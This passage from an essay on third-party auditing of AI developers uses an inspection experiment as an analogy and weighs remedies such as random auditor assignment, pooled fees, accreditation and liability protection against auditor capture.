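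Inspections rose from about two to four per plant each year, and the regulator cited more plants for violations. But in the preliminary results, pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. The researchers thought the effect was weak because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

The result suggests that sending more examiners to AI companies would achieve little unless officials acted on what they found. Government examiners also answer to politicians, who might want to suppress awkward findings. But the result doesn't show that private auditors are better than government inspectors, because the two experiments changed different things.

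### What each remedy would fix

| Remedy | The failure it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The developer picks a lenient auditor | The developer still controls access |
| Pooled fees | The auditor depends on the client's money | The auditor still depends on the client for access and free model use |
| Re-checks | The auditor skips work or reports falsely | Both teams may make the same mistake |
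| Accreditation | The auditor is incompetent | A competent auditor may still be lenient |
| Rotation | The auditor grows too close to the client | The new auditor knows less and may want to be invited back |
| Liability | The auditor doesn't pay for its mistakes | No auditor could pay for a catastrophe |
| Legal protection | The auditor fears a lawsuit over an honest finding | The developer can still refuse to work with it again |

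Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors to choose from. If only two organisations can competently assess biological risks, a developer that dislikes one still has an even chance of getting the other. Random assignment would work better for general tasks, such as checking whether staff followed the release procedure, and a lead auditor chosen this way could then hire the specialists.

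A central fund would be cheap by the industry's standards. At $1 million each, thorough audits of the five developers named above would cost $5 million a year, and repeating a fifth of the work would add about $1 million. If developers ran the fund together, auditors would depend on the industry as a whole. A regulator could run it instead, or insurers could pay for audits. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate reports. But their losses stop at the policy limit, so they have little reason to care how far the harm from a disaster exceeds it.

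Accreditation could help the field grow, as long as it doesn't become a barrier to new auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification with optional specialities such as biosecurity. They also propose extra training for academics, who already have many of the technical skills. Uncredentialed specialists could still do limited technical work on a team.

An auditor that can't be sued has less reason to be careful, but one that could be sued for all the damage a model causes might refuse to examine the most dangerous models, which need auditing most. It might also worry that a developer would sue over a critical report that hurt the developer's share price. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour protecting only auditors who follow good practice and act in good faith, and they warn against rules that would leave neither the auditor nor the developer responsible for harm. To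 apply this protection, courts would need standards of good practice, which nobody has yet agreed on.
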